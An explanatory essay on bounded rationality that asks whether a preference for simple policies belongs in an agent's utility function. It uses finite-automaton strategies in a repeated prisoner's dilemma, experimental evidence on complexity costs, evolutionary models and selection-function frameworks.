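# Should a preference for simple policies be part of an agent's utility function?

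## The question and the ideas it needs

A preference for simple policies is a tendency to favour rules of behaviour that are easy to state, remember or carry out. Suppose two shops deal with the same wholesaler every week. The first pays each invoice on time. The second does too, but it also keeps a record of deliveries and will permanently stop paying if the wholesaler ever fails to deliver. As long as the goods arrive, both shops pay the same sums and receive the same stock, so their policies earn the same, but the second policy is more complicated to carry out. If a shopkeeper prefers the simpler policy, it is not obvious where that preference belongs in a model of his behaviour. He may want simplicity in the way he wants money, or he may be unable to manage anything more complicated.

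Economists treat this question as part of bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory and ability to calculate. Herbert Simon urged economists to take up the subject in the 1950s. Formal models of policy simplicity followed about three decades later, when Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, described players who want a high average payoff and, subject to that, the smallest automaton that earns it. Whether a model puts simplicity in the utility function or elsewhere affects the behaviour it predicts when agents interact.

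### Policies, payoffs and utility functions

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it could face. "Take the umbrella if the forecast gives more than a 30% chance of rain, otherwise leave it" is a policy, while "take the umbrella today" is a single action. A policy includes plans for situations that may never come up. For example, the second shop's plan to stop paying is part of its policy even if the wholesaler never misses a week.

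A payoff is the number a player gets from what happens in the game, before any adjustment for how simple its policy was. For the shops, it could be weekly profit. A utility function gives each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average weighted by each outcome's probability. If someone gives a concert 10, a walk 6 and an evening at home 0, she will choose the walk over a coin flip between the concert and staying home, because the coin flip has an expected utility of only 5.

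Game theory texts often use "payoff" and "utility" interchangeably. This is harmless when players care only about what happens in the game. But it obscures the question here, because an agent that also cares about its policy can prefer one of two policies that give it equal payoffs.

A best response is a policy that no other policy beats, given what the other players do. If everyone else drives on the left, driving on the left is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of policy for each player in which every policy is a best response to the others. Everyone driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. Both definitions depend on what it means for one policy to beat another, which a preference for simplicity can change.

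### A prisoner's dilemma without end

One game, the prisoner's dilemma, is enough to explain most of the argument. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player plays D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. A single round therefore has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Rubinstein used a version with every payoff lower by one, as did Chen (2010) in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff doesn't change how policies compare, so their results also apply here.

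In a repeated game, the players meet again and can react to what happened earlier, as a shop and its wholesaler do. The game theory notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "stage game" for the game that recurs, which stays the same whatever the players did before. In the running example, the prisoner's dilemma repeats forever. This assumption suits players who expect another round after each one and don't plan around a last round, even if play eventually ends.

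Each player scores the endless stream of payoffs by its long-run average. If $u_t$ is the payoff in round $t$, the score is

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t .$$

Under this rule, no finite stretch of rounds makes any difference. A player who gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round has an average of 1.03 after a hundred rounds, and a score of exactly 1. (The main alternative is discounting, which gives earlier rounds more weight, so that the one-off gain would count for something.)

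The stage game has a single equilibrium. Repeating the game adds many more, including cooperative ones, and which of these remain depends on whether the preference for simplicity is placed in the agents' utility functions or elsewhere.

### Four machines

A policy for a repeated game can be very large. Each round has four possible results, so a player entering the sixth round could have seen any of 1,024 histories, and a policy can respond differently to each one. Comparing policies by simplicity therefore requires a compact way to write them down.

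Rubinstein represented a policy as a finite automaton, or machine. A machine has a finite number of states, one of which is the starting state, and each state specifies an action. After each round, the machine's current state and the opponent's last action determine the next state. The rule for choosing the next state doesn't cover the player's own mistakes, since a player who runs the machine makes none. There are some policies that no finite machine can carry out. For example, a policy that alternates between cooperating once and defecting, with one more defection each time, would need infinitely many states to keep count.

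The running example needs only four machines. None of them has two states with the same action, so the table names each state by its action.

| Machine | State | Next state if the opponent plays C | Next state if the opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C (start) | C | C |
| Always defect | D (start) | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C (start) | C | D |
| | D | D | D |
| Punish-first | D (start) | D | C |
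| | C | C | D |

Always cooperate and always defect have one state each and ignore the opponent. Grim trigger, the second shop's strategy, cooperates until the opponent defects once, and then defects forever. Punish-first starts by defecting and switches to cooperating only after the opponent has defected too. It then cooperates until the opponent defects again, which returns it to its starting state.

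When two copies of punish-first meet, both defect in round one. Each other's defection switches them to cooperation, and they cooperate from round two onwards. Against always defect, punish-first alternates forever between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, for payoffs of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Against always cooperate, it defects in every round and gets 4 each time, because only an opponent's defection would switch it to cooperation.

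Any two finite machines end up in a cycle of this kind, because they have only finitely many pairs of states. Two machines with two states each have four possible pairs, so some pair must recur within the first five rounds, and the play repeats from then on. The long-run average is the average over the cycle. The next table gives the row machine's average against the column machine.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Grim trigger | Punish-first |
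|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Grim trigger** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Punish-first** | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The best response to always cooperate scores 4, and no policy outside the table can do better. The best response to grim trigger scores 3, and two machines reach that score, always cooperate with one state and grim trigger itself with two. As with the pair of shops, payoff alone gives a player no reason to choose between them.

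### Measuring complexity

So far, "simpler" has meant "fewer states". A complexity measure is any rule that ranks or scores policies by how complicated they are. The number of states is one such measure, and the length of a policy's shortest written description is another. Counting states matches intuition in easy cases. Grim trigger needs two states, while a policy that answers each defection with three rounds of punishment and then forgives needs at least four, as Rubinstein pointed out.

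Machines with different numbers of states can carry out the same policy. For example, a machine that always cooperates could have two states or twenty, as long as every state outputs C. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, therefore defined a strategy's complexity as the size of the smallest machine that can carry it out. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* uses the same definition.

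Rubinstein himself called his measure naive. He imagined that maintaining each state in a player's machine slightly reduces the player's utility, however often the machine visits that state. This penalty reflects the burden of running the policy but not the work of finding it, so a player in this model may do very hard calculations to discover that a very simple machine is best. The measure also ignores the transitions, the arrows from state to state, which could add to the burden.

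Which machine is simpler can depend on the measure, as two others that Chen proposed show. Both leave out threat states. A threat state is one that the machine can never leave, and whose action holds the opponent to the lowest payoff that the machine's owner can force on it, which is 1 in the running example. Grim trigger's D state is a threat state. One measure counts the remaining states, and grim trigger and always cooperate have one each. The other counts the transitions between the remaining states. Grim trigger has one, because it stays in C only when the opponent plays C, while always cooperate has two, because it stays in C either way. So always cooperate is simpler by total number of states, but grim trigger is simpler by Chen's count of transitions. A claim that an agent prefers simple policies therefore means little without a measure of simplicity.

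A complexity measure is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. A call centre that judges its staff by average call length will get shorter calls, some of them because staff hang up on customers with difficult problems. The number of states stands in for whatever makes a policy hard to run, and an agent that minimises only that number has no reason to keep the transitions simple. Payoff can be a proxy too, when it only partly captures what the person who specified it cared about.

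### Four places for simplicity

With a measure in hand, a model can make room for simplicity in four ways.

1. With an additive cost, the agent multiplies the complexity of its policy by a fixed price, subtracts the result from its payoff, and maximises what is left.
2. With a tie-break, the agent ranks policies by payoff and looks at complexity only when two payoffs are equal.
3. With a complexity limit, the agent faces a ceiling on complexity and compares the policies under it by payoff alone.
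4. With a changed definition of equilibrium, the players compare payoffs only, but the theory keeps just those Nash equilibria that no player can simplify alone without destroying the equilibrium, which Chen calls lean equilibria.

An additive cost and a tie-break both change what the player wants. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) lets preferences depend on both payoff and complexity, which allows for either approach, and works out the tie-break in most detail. A complexity limit changes what the player can do, without changing what the player wants. Lean equilibrium changes which combinations of policies the theory accepts as stable, and leaves the payoffs and the available policies the same.

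## Why an agent would prefer simple policies

An agent's reason for wanting a simple policy determines which of the four treatments fits it. One shopkeeper might give up his delivery record because he is busy, and another because he finds it fussy, and both would then follow the same policy. But if an assistant offers to keep the record for free, only the second still has a reason to refuse.

### Costs of running a policy

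A complicated policy can take more time and memory to run, and it can break down more often. These are consequences of the policy, so an agent can weigh them like any others. For example, if a policy requires a record that takes an assistant twenty minutes a week to keep, and the assistant earns $15 an hour, the record costs $5 a week.

A policy with more steps has more chances to fail. Suppose a worker has a 2% chance of slipping on each step of a procedure, independently of the other steps, and any slip makes the procedure fail, at a cost of $50. A two-step procedure fails about 4% of the time, for an expected loss of about $2. A ten-step procedure fails about 18% of the time, for an expected loss of about $9. An agent that avoids the longer procedure for this reason needs a decent estimate of the losses, but its utility function doesn't need to include a preference for simplicity.

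The penalty for complexity also depends on circumstances. If software keeps the delivery record, following the policy takes almost no effort, although the policy is as complicated as before. Sometimes an agent faces a limit on complexity that no penalty can represent. For example, a shopkeeper who can't remember which of his forty suppliers has ever missed a delivery won't remember if he is paid more.

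### Being easy to predict

Simple policies can also benefit an agent because other people can predict them and respond accordingly. An opponent who knows that she faces grim trigger does best to cooperate, which gives the grim trigger player a payoff of 3 per round. The payoff table already includes that 3, so if a model accounts for the other players' responses, a separate bonus for being predictable counts the same benefit twice.

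Simpler policies probably tend to be easier both to carry out and for others to predict. "I pay what I owe on the day it is due" is short and easy to follow, it doesn't depend on how the week has gone, and a stranger who hears it can work out what the speaker will do. Someone who acts on principles like this may feel no conflict between the two kinds of simplicity. But a policy can be easy to carry out and still hard to predict if it depends on something other people can't see.

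Suppose a shop reorders whenever its shelf looks half empty. This takes one glance and no memory, but the wholesaler can't see the shelf, so the orders look random to her. The shop could instead order every second Tuesday, move the order to Wednesday after a public holiday, and look up the quantity in a seasonal table. That is more work for the shop, but a wholesaler with the same calendar and table can predict every order. Suppose the shop's effort is worth $1 a week with the glance and $4 with the calendar. The shopkeeper will use the glance if he wants to minimise his own effort, but the calendar if he wants to minimise the wholesaler's.

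His best choice depends on how the wholesaler responds. If she gives a discount worth $10 a week for predictable orders, the calendar leaves the shop $7 a week better off than the glance. If the discount is only $2, the calendar leaves the shop $1 worse off. A shopkeeper who values predictability at an extra $5 on top of the discount will choose the calendar in both cases, and lose $1 a week in the second.

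Predictability can also hurt an agent. A policy of always cooperating is completely predictable, and an opponent who anticipates it will defect in every round, leaving the agent with 0. *Response To: Who Likes Simple Rules?*, an online forum post, describes a similar danger outside games. Someone who writes a consideration into an explicit rule gives others evidence to blame or sue him for it, so he may want a complicated procedure that hides what he considered. In cases like these, a fixed bonus for predictability would reward the agent for something that harms it.

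Other people usually have to infer a policy from behaviour, too. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, subjects built machine-like models to fit histories of play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When several strategies fitted a history equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes. Always cooperating and playing grim trigger produce identical histories against a cooperative opponent. A player who would never retaliate may therefore be protected by a reputation for retaliating, though not against an opponent who saw the policy itself.

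*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a simple proposal that benefits the proposer because of how other people respond to it. Three people divided a sum of money by majority vote. One person proposed a split, and if it failed, the game either ended or moved to another proposal, with a maximum of one, two or three rounds. In theory, the proposer should find the partner with the weaker bargaining position, offer just enough to win that vote, and give the third person nothing.

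Students at Caltech did roughly this when there was one round. Among their offers to a single weak partner, only 9% split the money equally with that partner. With three rounds, where it is much harder to work out who is weak, 62% did. Much of the reason lies in the voting. Inequality in an offer had no effect on votes in the one-round games, but it made people more likely to vote no in the three-round games. Given how people actually voted, the most profitable proposal at Caltech kept 76% for the proposer with one round and 53% with three. A purely selfish proposer would have moved towards equal splits as well. (The experiment varied the complexity of the game and not of the proposals, so it is indirect evidence about simple policies.)

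### Liking simplicity, and having to be simple

An agent may also prefer simple policies for their own sake, as a mathematician may prefer a short proof to a long one although both establish the theorem. We can test for this preference by imagining that a machine carries out either policy for free and without errors, nobody watches, and the results are identical. An agent that still chooses the simpler policy cares about the policy itself. Because the results are identical, a utility function can represent this preference only if it ranks policies as well as results. The preference acts as an additive cost if the agent would give up some payoff for a simpler policy, and as a tie-break if it wouldn't.

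Finally, the preference may belong to someone other than the agent. A hospital may require its nurses to follow a short written protocol because inspectors can check it, while an experienced nurse would rather use her judgement. Developers who want to understand an AI system's behaviour are in the hospital's position. For the nurse, the protocol is a limit on her actions or, if the hospital fines her for departing from it, a financial cost. If we wrote a preference for protocols into her utility function, we would misdescribe her and wrongly predict that she would keep following the protocol after the inspections stopped.

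### What people pay to avoid extra states

In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) measured how much people dislike carrying out complicated rules. Each of his 275 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked through 14 rules of the form "type X until you see B, then type Y forever". This is the structure of grim trigger, a strategy for repeated games, but the subjects were not playing a game. The computer showed a random letter after each choice, and a subject had to type all 20 choices correctly to qualify for payment.

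For each rule, subjects then used a slider to state the lowest payment they would accept to carry it out again instead of typing a single letter over and over for $2. The computer drew a payment between $2 and $6. Under the terms of the task, a subject would get the rule, at that payment, only if the draw was at least as high as her stated figure. Because the draw set the payment, overstating or understating her figure could only hurt her. Oprea took the amount by which her figure exceeded $2 as the cost of the rule.

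| Rule | States in the description | Mean cost | Mean time | Share of attempts with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2 | $0.69 | 15 seconds | 1% |
| Switch on one letter, switch back on the other | 2 | $1.00 | 57 seconds | 8% |
| The same behaviour, described at twice the length | 4 | $1.79 | 73 seconds | 9% |
| Switch after seeing a letter three times, then start over | 4 | $1.23 | 49 seconds | 7% |
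| Four states with no shorter description | 4 | $1.73 | 74 seconds | 16% |

On average, an extra state added about $0.24 to the cost of a rule. An extra transition, which gives the person one more event to watch for, added about half as much. Rules that end in a state they never leave, such as grim trigger, cost about $0.24 less. The number of states is therefore a reasonable but incomplete proxy for how burdensome people find a rule. For instance, counting to three is much easier than following four separate instructions, although a finite machine needs four states for either.

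The second and third rows are hard to reconcile with the theory. Both rules prescribe the same choices after every sequence of letters, so they are equally complex under Ben-Porath's definition, which goes by the smallest machine that can carry out the rule. Yet subjects wanted $0.79 more to take on the longer description, and they didn't find the shorter version for themselves. The extra money they wanted therefore depended on how they thought of the rule, and a utility function that assigns one complexity number to each policy can't represent that.

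Practice also changed the price. One group of subjects carried out a four-state rule ten times and then priced it again. Among the 42 who had made almost no mistakes earlier, the price fell by about $0.48, the cost of about two states. When Oprea swapped the letters but kept the structure, about half of that reduction disappeared.

Another group of 54 subjects saw all 20 letters at the start and had to forecast the last choice of someone who followed the rule perfectly. Their costs were about $0.30 higher than those of people who carried the rules out, but the pattern across rules was much the same. This supports the view that rules that are hard to carry out are also hard to predict, at least for someone who has the rule in writing and can see everything it depends on, neither of which is true of the wholesaler in the earlier example.

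### A cost, a tie-break or a limit?

Oprea's results are evidence that most people don't use simplicity only to break ties. Someone who considered complexity only when payoffs were equal would accept a cent more than $2 to carry out any rule she could follow reliably. Just under 10% of subjects asked for nothing extra, and even they may have been indifferent to complexity or enjoyed it.

The risk of losing the payment through a mistake explains only part of the remainder. A subject who cared about expected money and had a 1% chance of failing at grim trigger would need about $0.02 extra, but the mean amount subjects required was $0.69. For the last rule in the table, with a 16% failure rate, she would need about $0.38, but the mean was $1.73. People also weren't paying to get home sooner. In the later sessions everybody had to wait for the whole group to finish, and the results didn't differ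 significantly from those of the earlier sessions.

A hard limit doesn't explain these prices either, because most subjects could follow the rules. The median subject made a mistake on one rule out of 14, and the most common number of mistakes was zero. But Oprea only tested rules with up to four states, and there may be a limit above that. Within that range, an additive cost fits best, though the cost per state wasn't quite constant. With transitions held constant, going from two states to three added $0.29, and going from three to four added $0.18.

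People also give up money for simplicity when they choose their own rules. Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, used bandit tasks, in which a person chooses repeatedly between options and learns from the results which one pays better. Most subjects used rules with fewer states than the best rule needs, and often earned less as a result. When the computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the complicated, optimal rules. If they had liked simple rules for their own sake, they should have kept using them, so the burden of keeping track was mostly what held them back. But the computer would help both people who find tracking tiresome and people who can't do it, so this comparison can't show which of these the subjects were.

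People also favour simple strategies in games, but part of the reason may be what they expect other players to do. Jones (2014), in *Strategic Complexity and Cooperation*, made cooperative strategies harder to carry out in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by making the action for cooperating or for defecting depend on a changing state. Subjects became less likely to use a cooperative strategy and more likely to use a simpler selfish one. Some may have been saving effort. Others may have expected their opponents to save effort, which would make defecting the better reply. Guan and Oprea (2024), in *Three Faces of Complexity in Strategic Choice*, also found that people favour simple strategies in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas. According to Agranov and colleagues, the study also found that simplicity can make a strategy focal, meaning that players settle on it because it stands out. Players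 then have a reason to choose the strategy for its payoff, because others expect it.

An additive penalty for complexity describes choices between lotteries less well. *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion* (Georgalos and Nabil, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which lotteries differed in their number of possible outcomes. It compared models that adjust a lottery's expected value or utility for complexity with a "toolbox" model, in which a person picks from a stock of simple decision rules. The toolbox model fitted most subjects better and was also better at predicting their other choices. A small stock of rules is closer to a limit on complexity than to a penalty for it. But the number of outcomes is a property of the lottery, not of the policy for choosing between lotteries, so this result doesn't overturn Oprea's.

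### One game or many

Oprea's subjects put a price on one rule at a time. For an agent that meets many kinds of situation, the total complexity of its rules matters, and one general rule can be less complex than a collection of simple ones. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022), in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, study this in an evolving population, where strategies with higher fitness spread. Fitness is the payoff from the game minus a penalty for complexity.

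In their main example, two players each choose a number. If player $i$ chooses $a_i$ and player $j$ chooses $a_j$, player $i$ gets

$$u_i = a_i(\kappa a_j + m - a_i),$$

where $m$ is a positive constant. When $\kappa$ is positive, each player gains from a higher number on the other side, as two neighbouring shops might gain from each other's advertising. When $\kappa$ is negative, each player loses from it, as with two boats that fish the same lake.

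Some players use a fixed action, which is the same number against every opponent. Others are utility maximisers, who work out a best response to the opponent they face. What they maximise is

$$V_i = u_i + \alpha u_j .$$

A positive $\alpha$ means altruism, a negative one means spite, and zero means plain self-interest. Players can see each other's strategies before they choose.

Take $m = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. Two self-interested maximisers each choose 2/3 and get about 0.444. Two maximisers with $\alpha = 1/3$ each choose 3/4 and get about 0.469. Altruism can raise a player's own payoff here because his opponent can see it. When she sees that he values her payoff, she expects a higher number from him, so her own best number rises, and he gains from that. If everyone must be a utility maximiser, $\alpha = 1/3$ is the only evolutionarily stable value, so a rare newcomer with any other value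 does worse and dies out. With a negative $\kappa$, the stable value is spiteful, because an opponent who sees the spite chooses a lower number, and the spiteful player gains from that.

This result can fail when some agents play a fixed action. Suppose that everyone has $\alpha = 1/3$ and a newcomer always plays 3/4. The others reply with 3/4, as they do among themselves, so the newcomer also gets 0.469. If working out best responses reduces the maximisers' payoffs even slightly, the newcomer does better and spreads. A population that always plays 3/4 doesn't last either, because the reply that earns most against 3/4 is about 0.69. A population that always plays 2/3 does last, because 2/3 is the best reply to itself. A maximiser who works this out earns the same payoff, minus the deduction for working it out.

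DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in a general class of symmetric two-player games, any positive penalty on utility maximisers leaves only one Nash equilibrium, in which everybody plays the fixed action that self-interested players would choose. The size of the penalty doesn't matter because it only separates strategies with equal payoffs. A tie-break in favour of fixed actions would work equally well.

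With several games, the size of the complexity penalty matters a great deal. Suppose that players split their time equally between a game with $\kappa = 0.5$ and one with $\kappa = -0.5$, where the suitable fixed actions are 2/3 and 2/5. The model penalises a strategy for each different number it stores. At 0.002 per number, one of the values used in the simulations, storing both actions carries a penalty of 0.004. A utility maximiser stores only $\alpha$, so its penalty is 0.002 plus 0.00001 for optimising. A self-interested maximiser therefore gets the same payoffs as the pair of fixed actions with about half the penalty. Using one fixed action in both games would also reduce the penalty by 0.002, but it would lose about 0.018 in payoff against opponents who play 2/3 and 2/5.

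Once maximisers have taken over, altruism or spite can be advantageous again. In simulations with populations of ten, a large enough penalty per stored number usually produced a population of maximisers with the same value of $\alpha$. That value depended on the mix of games, and equal shares of the two games above produced mild altruism. When the games barely differed, or when one was very rare, always playing one fixed action won instead.

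The general rule isn't always good for the population that adopts it. DiGiovanni and colleagues found that, with a complexity penalty of 0.0015, every mix of the two games they tried led to maximisers with other-regarding preferences. Total payoffs were the highest in the comparison when up to 70% of the games had the negative $\kappa$, but nearly the lowest when 90% did.

The multi-game result comes from simulations, not a proof, and it requires the penalty per stored number to be at least 100 times the penalty for optimising. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but they defend it using the economist David Cooper's distinction between one-time and recurring burdens. Developing a general way of deciding is a one-time burden, which may matter only between strategies that are otherwise equally good, whereas learning a separate habit for every situation, and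 recognising when to use it, is a recurring one. The model does not establish how large these burdens are for real animals or people, which is an empirical question.

In this model, complexity reduces fitness, but the utility function that survives contains only the two players' payoffs. A pressure towards simple policies can therefore determine what an agent values without simplicity being one of the things it values.

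## What a utility function can and cannot express about simplicity

Agents that care only about payoffs can still end up with simple policies, as they did in the evolutionary simulations. But they have no reason to choose the simpler of two policies with the same results. Whether a utility function can give them a reason depends on what counts as an outcome.

### Equal outcomes, equal utility

Let $P(w\mid x)$ be the probability that policy $x$ leads to outcome $w$, and let $v(w)$ be the utility of that outcome. The expected utility of the policy is

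$$EU(x)=\sum_w P(w\mid x)\,v(w).$$

The policy affects this sum only through the probabilities. If another policy $y$ gives every outcome the same probability as $x$ does, the two sums match term by term, so $EU(x)=EU(y)$ for any $v$. The agent is then indifferent between the policies, even if one has two states and the other has two million.

Always cooperate and grim trigger are tied in this way against an opponent who uses grim trigger. Letting utility depend on the whole history of play instead of the average payoff doesn't break the tie, since the histories are identical too. Neither does replacing expected utility with another way of judging risk. For example, the two policies have the same worst possible outcome, so an agent who judges policies by their worst outcome would still rank them equally.

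Uncertainty about the opponent can break the tie, but for reasons that have nothing to do with simplicity. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the opponent uses grim trigger and a 1% chance that he always defects. Always cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.97, while grim trigger has 2.98 because it earns 1 instead of 0 against a player who always defects. The agent now strictly prefers grim trigger, even though it has more states.

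A utility function over outcomes can miss other concerns in the same way. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) discusses a contest in which three judges choose between contestants A and B by majority vote. One judge cares only about voting for the winner. If the other two vote for A, then A wins whatever he does, but he still prefers to vote for A. A utility function over winners can't express this preference because it has to assign the same utility to voting for A and voting for B.

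### Optimisers

We need a broader model of choice to describe agents who do choose the simpler policy. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2018) represents an agent by a function that takes a decision problem and returns the options the agent might choose. The paper calls this a selection function. It is also known as an optimiser, although the agent doesn't have to maximise anything.

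A decision problem, or task, is a function $u: X\to R$ that assigns a result in $R$ to each option in $X$. An optimiser is then a function

$$\psi:(X\to R)\to \mathcal{P}(X),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(X)$ is the collection of all subsets of $X$. The set $\psi(u)$ contains the options that the agent might choose in task $u$. If it contains several, the model doesn't specify which one the agent will take, or how likely each one is.

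Suppose a player faces grim trigger. The player's options are the four machines, and the result of each option is its average payoff. The task assigns 3 to always cooperate, 1 to always defect, 3 to grim trigger and 0.5 to punish-first. The table shows what five optimisers do with this task.

| Optimiser | Rule | Options returned | Consequentialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Highest payoff | Always cooperate, grim trigger | Yes |
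| Satisficer | At least as good as always defect | Always cooperate, always defect, grim trigger | Yes |
| Runner-up | Second-highest payoff | Always defect | Yes |
| Tie-breaker | Fewest states among the highest payoffs | Always cooperate | No |
| Loyalist | Grim trigger, whatever the payoffs | Grim trigger | No |

An optimiser is consequentialist if it treats options with the same result alike. Formally, whenever $u(x)=u(x')$, the set $\psi(u)$ contains either both $x$ and $x'$ or neither. Hedges and colleagues (2015) call such a selection function closed. Always cooperate and grim trigger both earn 3 here, but the tie-breaker selects only the first, so "choose the simplest of the payoff-maximising options" is not a consequentialist rule.

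The satisficer and the runner-up are both consequentialist, though neither maximises payoff. A rule that depends only on payoffs won't favour simple policies, whether or not it maximises them. A rule that subtracts a penalty for complexity from the payoff isn't consequentialist, because it ranks a one-state machine above a two-state machine with the same payoff, however small the penalty.

A complexity limit is different because it can change the set of options without changing the rule for choosing among them. Suppose a player can run only one-state machines and faces punish-first. Among all four machines, the best reply is punish-first, which earns 3. If the limit applies after maximisation, it removes punish-first and leaves nothing. If the limit applies before maximisation, the player is an ordinary maximiser with fewer options, and she chooses always defect, which earns 2.5.

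### Making the policy part of the outcome

A model can allow for a preference between policies by recording the policy in the outcome. Instead of the payoff $u(x)$, the task assigns to policy $x$ the pair

$$u'(x)=(x,u(x)).$$

When the opponent plays grim trigger, always cooperate now leads to (always cooperate, 3), and grim trigger leads to (grim trigger, 3). A utility function can assign different values to these outcomes. With an additive penalty for complexity, it could be $v(x,r)=r-\lambda c(x)$, where $r$ is the payoff, $c(x)$ is the number of states in policy $x$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per state. If $\lambda=0.1$, always cooperate gets 2.9 and grim trigger gets 2.8.

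The drawback is that the result no longer describes only what happens in the world. A spectator could check that a player earned 3, but the pair also describes how she produced her moves, which a spectator can't see and which makes no difference to her opponent. As Hedges and colleagues point out, all the players in a game share one function from their choices to outcomes, so a modeller who enlarges the outcomes to suit one player must redefine them for everybody.

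The change also makes consequentialism trivial to satisfy. Different policies now always lead to different outcomes, so the condition about equal results never applies and every optimiser satisfies it. The loyalist does, and so would an agent who superstitiously avoids machines with an even number of states.

A more modest change records only the complexity of the policy, so that the outcome is $(c(x),u(x))$. The tie-breaker and an agent with an additive cost are both consequentialist about these outcomes. The loyalist isn't, because tit for tat, a machine that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, also has two states and earns 3 against grim trigger. This version therefore rules out some behaviour, which makes it more informative than one that permits any behaviour.

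The outcome should sometimes include the cost of carrying out the policy. The wages a shopkeeper pays for keeping a delivery record are as real as the price of the goods, so a payoff that omits them is incomplete. But if he turns down free help with the record because he finds keeping one fussy, only a preference about the policy itself can explain his choice.

### Does every agent maximise something?

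Someone might object that optimisers are an unnecessary complication. If outcomes can include anything, nearly every pattern of choice maximises some utility function, so it would be easier to keep the familiar theory and look for the right function.

A theorem in the 2018 paper by Hedges and colleagues supports this objection. It applies to any game in which each player's optimiser always returns at least one option. We can give each player a utility of 1 if her current option is among those her optimiser would return, given what the others are doing, and 0 if it isn't. A player with 0 can always switch to an option that gives her 1, because her own switch doesn't change the task she faces. So if nobody randomises, a combination of options is stable exactly when everyone gets 1, and these are the same combinations that were stable for the original agents.

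Hedges and colleagues reply that two models can predict the same choices but give different causes for them. They describe a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. We could invent preferences that make this wine his favourite, but he may only be following a habit. Changing the wine list shows the difference. When the list has bottles at $20, $30 and $40, he orders the $30 bottle. If the restaurant adds a $50 bottle, he orders the $40 one, which he could have had before. No fixed ranking of the bottles fits both choices, so the invented utility function would have to change with the list.

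The utilities of 0 and 1 have a similar weakness. We can't write them down until we know what the agent would choose, and they may not predict what she does in a new situation. In the running example, a tie-breaking player gets 1 for always cooperate against grim trigger, and 1 for punish-first against punish-first. Her other machines get 0 in both cases. Now suppose she thinks her opponent is equally likely to use grim trigger or punish-first.

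| Her machine | Expected payoff | Expected value of the 0–1 utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Always defect | 1.75 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 2.75 | 0 |
| Punish-first | 1.75 | 0.5 |

A player who puts payoff first will choose grim trigger, but the constructed utility ties it for last place with always defect. This utility depends only on which option is best against each opponent, not on how much she loses by choosing another. Hedges and colleagues recommend the construction as a simple way to handle randomised choices, and it gives the result they expect in one of their voting games. The table shows that it can go badly wrong when the sizes of the payoffs matter.

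The objection does show that no behaviour can prove an agent lacks a utility function if we can define the outcomes after seeing the behaviour. The claim that a utility function can't express a preference for simplicity holds only when the outcomes are fixed in advance and don't include the policy.

### When a price can replace a tie-break

Once complexity is part of the outcome, a tie-break may seem to be just an additive cost with a very low price. With finitely many policies and a known opponent, this is correct. Let $\delta$ be the smallest gap between two different payoffs and $K$ the largest difference in complexity between two policies. Choose a price $\lambda$ above zero and below $\delta/K$. If $x$ earns more than $y$, then

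$$u(x)-u(y)\;\ge\;\delta\;>\;\lambda K\;\ge\;\lambda\,(c(x)-c(y)),$$

and therefore $u(x)-\lambda c(x)>u(y)-\lambda c(y)$. The extra complexity of $x$ can never cancel its higher payoff. If $x$ and $y$ earn the same, the one with lower complexity wins, because the price is positive.

When two of the four machines earn different payoffs against the same opponent, the gap is at least 0.5, and their complexity differs by at most one state. Any penalty below 0.5 per state therefore leads to the same choices as the tie-break. Against punish-first, for example, a penalty of 0.4 leaves punish-first with 2.2 and always defect with 2.1, so the player still chooses the machine with the higher payoff. At a penalty of 0.6, the values are 1.8 and 1.9, and she switches to always defect. A penalty below 0.5 also gives the same equilibria among these machines as the tie-break, if nobody randomises.

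With infinitely many policies, the gaps between payoffs can shrink towards zero. Suppose the opponent always cooperates, and consider a machine that cooperates for $n-1$ rounds, defects once, then repeats. It needs $n$ states and earns an average of $3+1/n$. If simplicity only breaks ties, the agent prefers this machine to one that always cooperates for every $n$, because always cooperating earns only 3. With a penalty of 0.01 per state, the one-state machine that always cooperates scores 2.99. The $n$-state machine scores higher when $n$ is 10, with 3.00, but lower when $n$ is 11, with about 2.98. Lowering the penalty to 0.0001 only delays this reversal until $n$ is 101.

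Reducing the penalty for each additional state doesn't solve this. Any penalty that rises with complexity is positive for going from one state to two, and at least as large for going from one to $n$. When $n$ is large enough, the gain of $1/n$ is smaller than the penalty.

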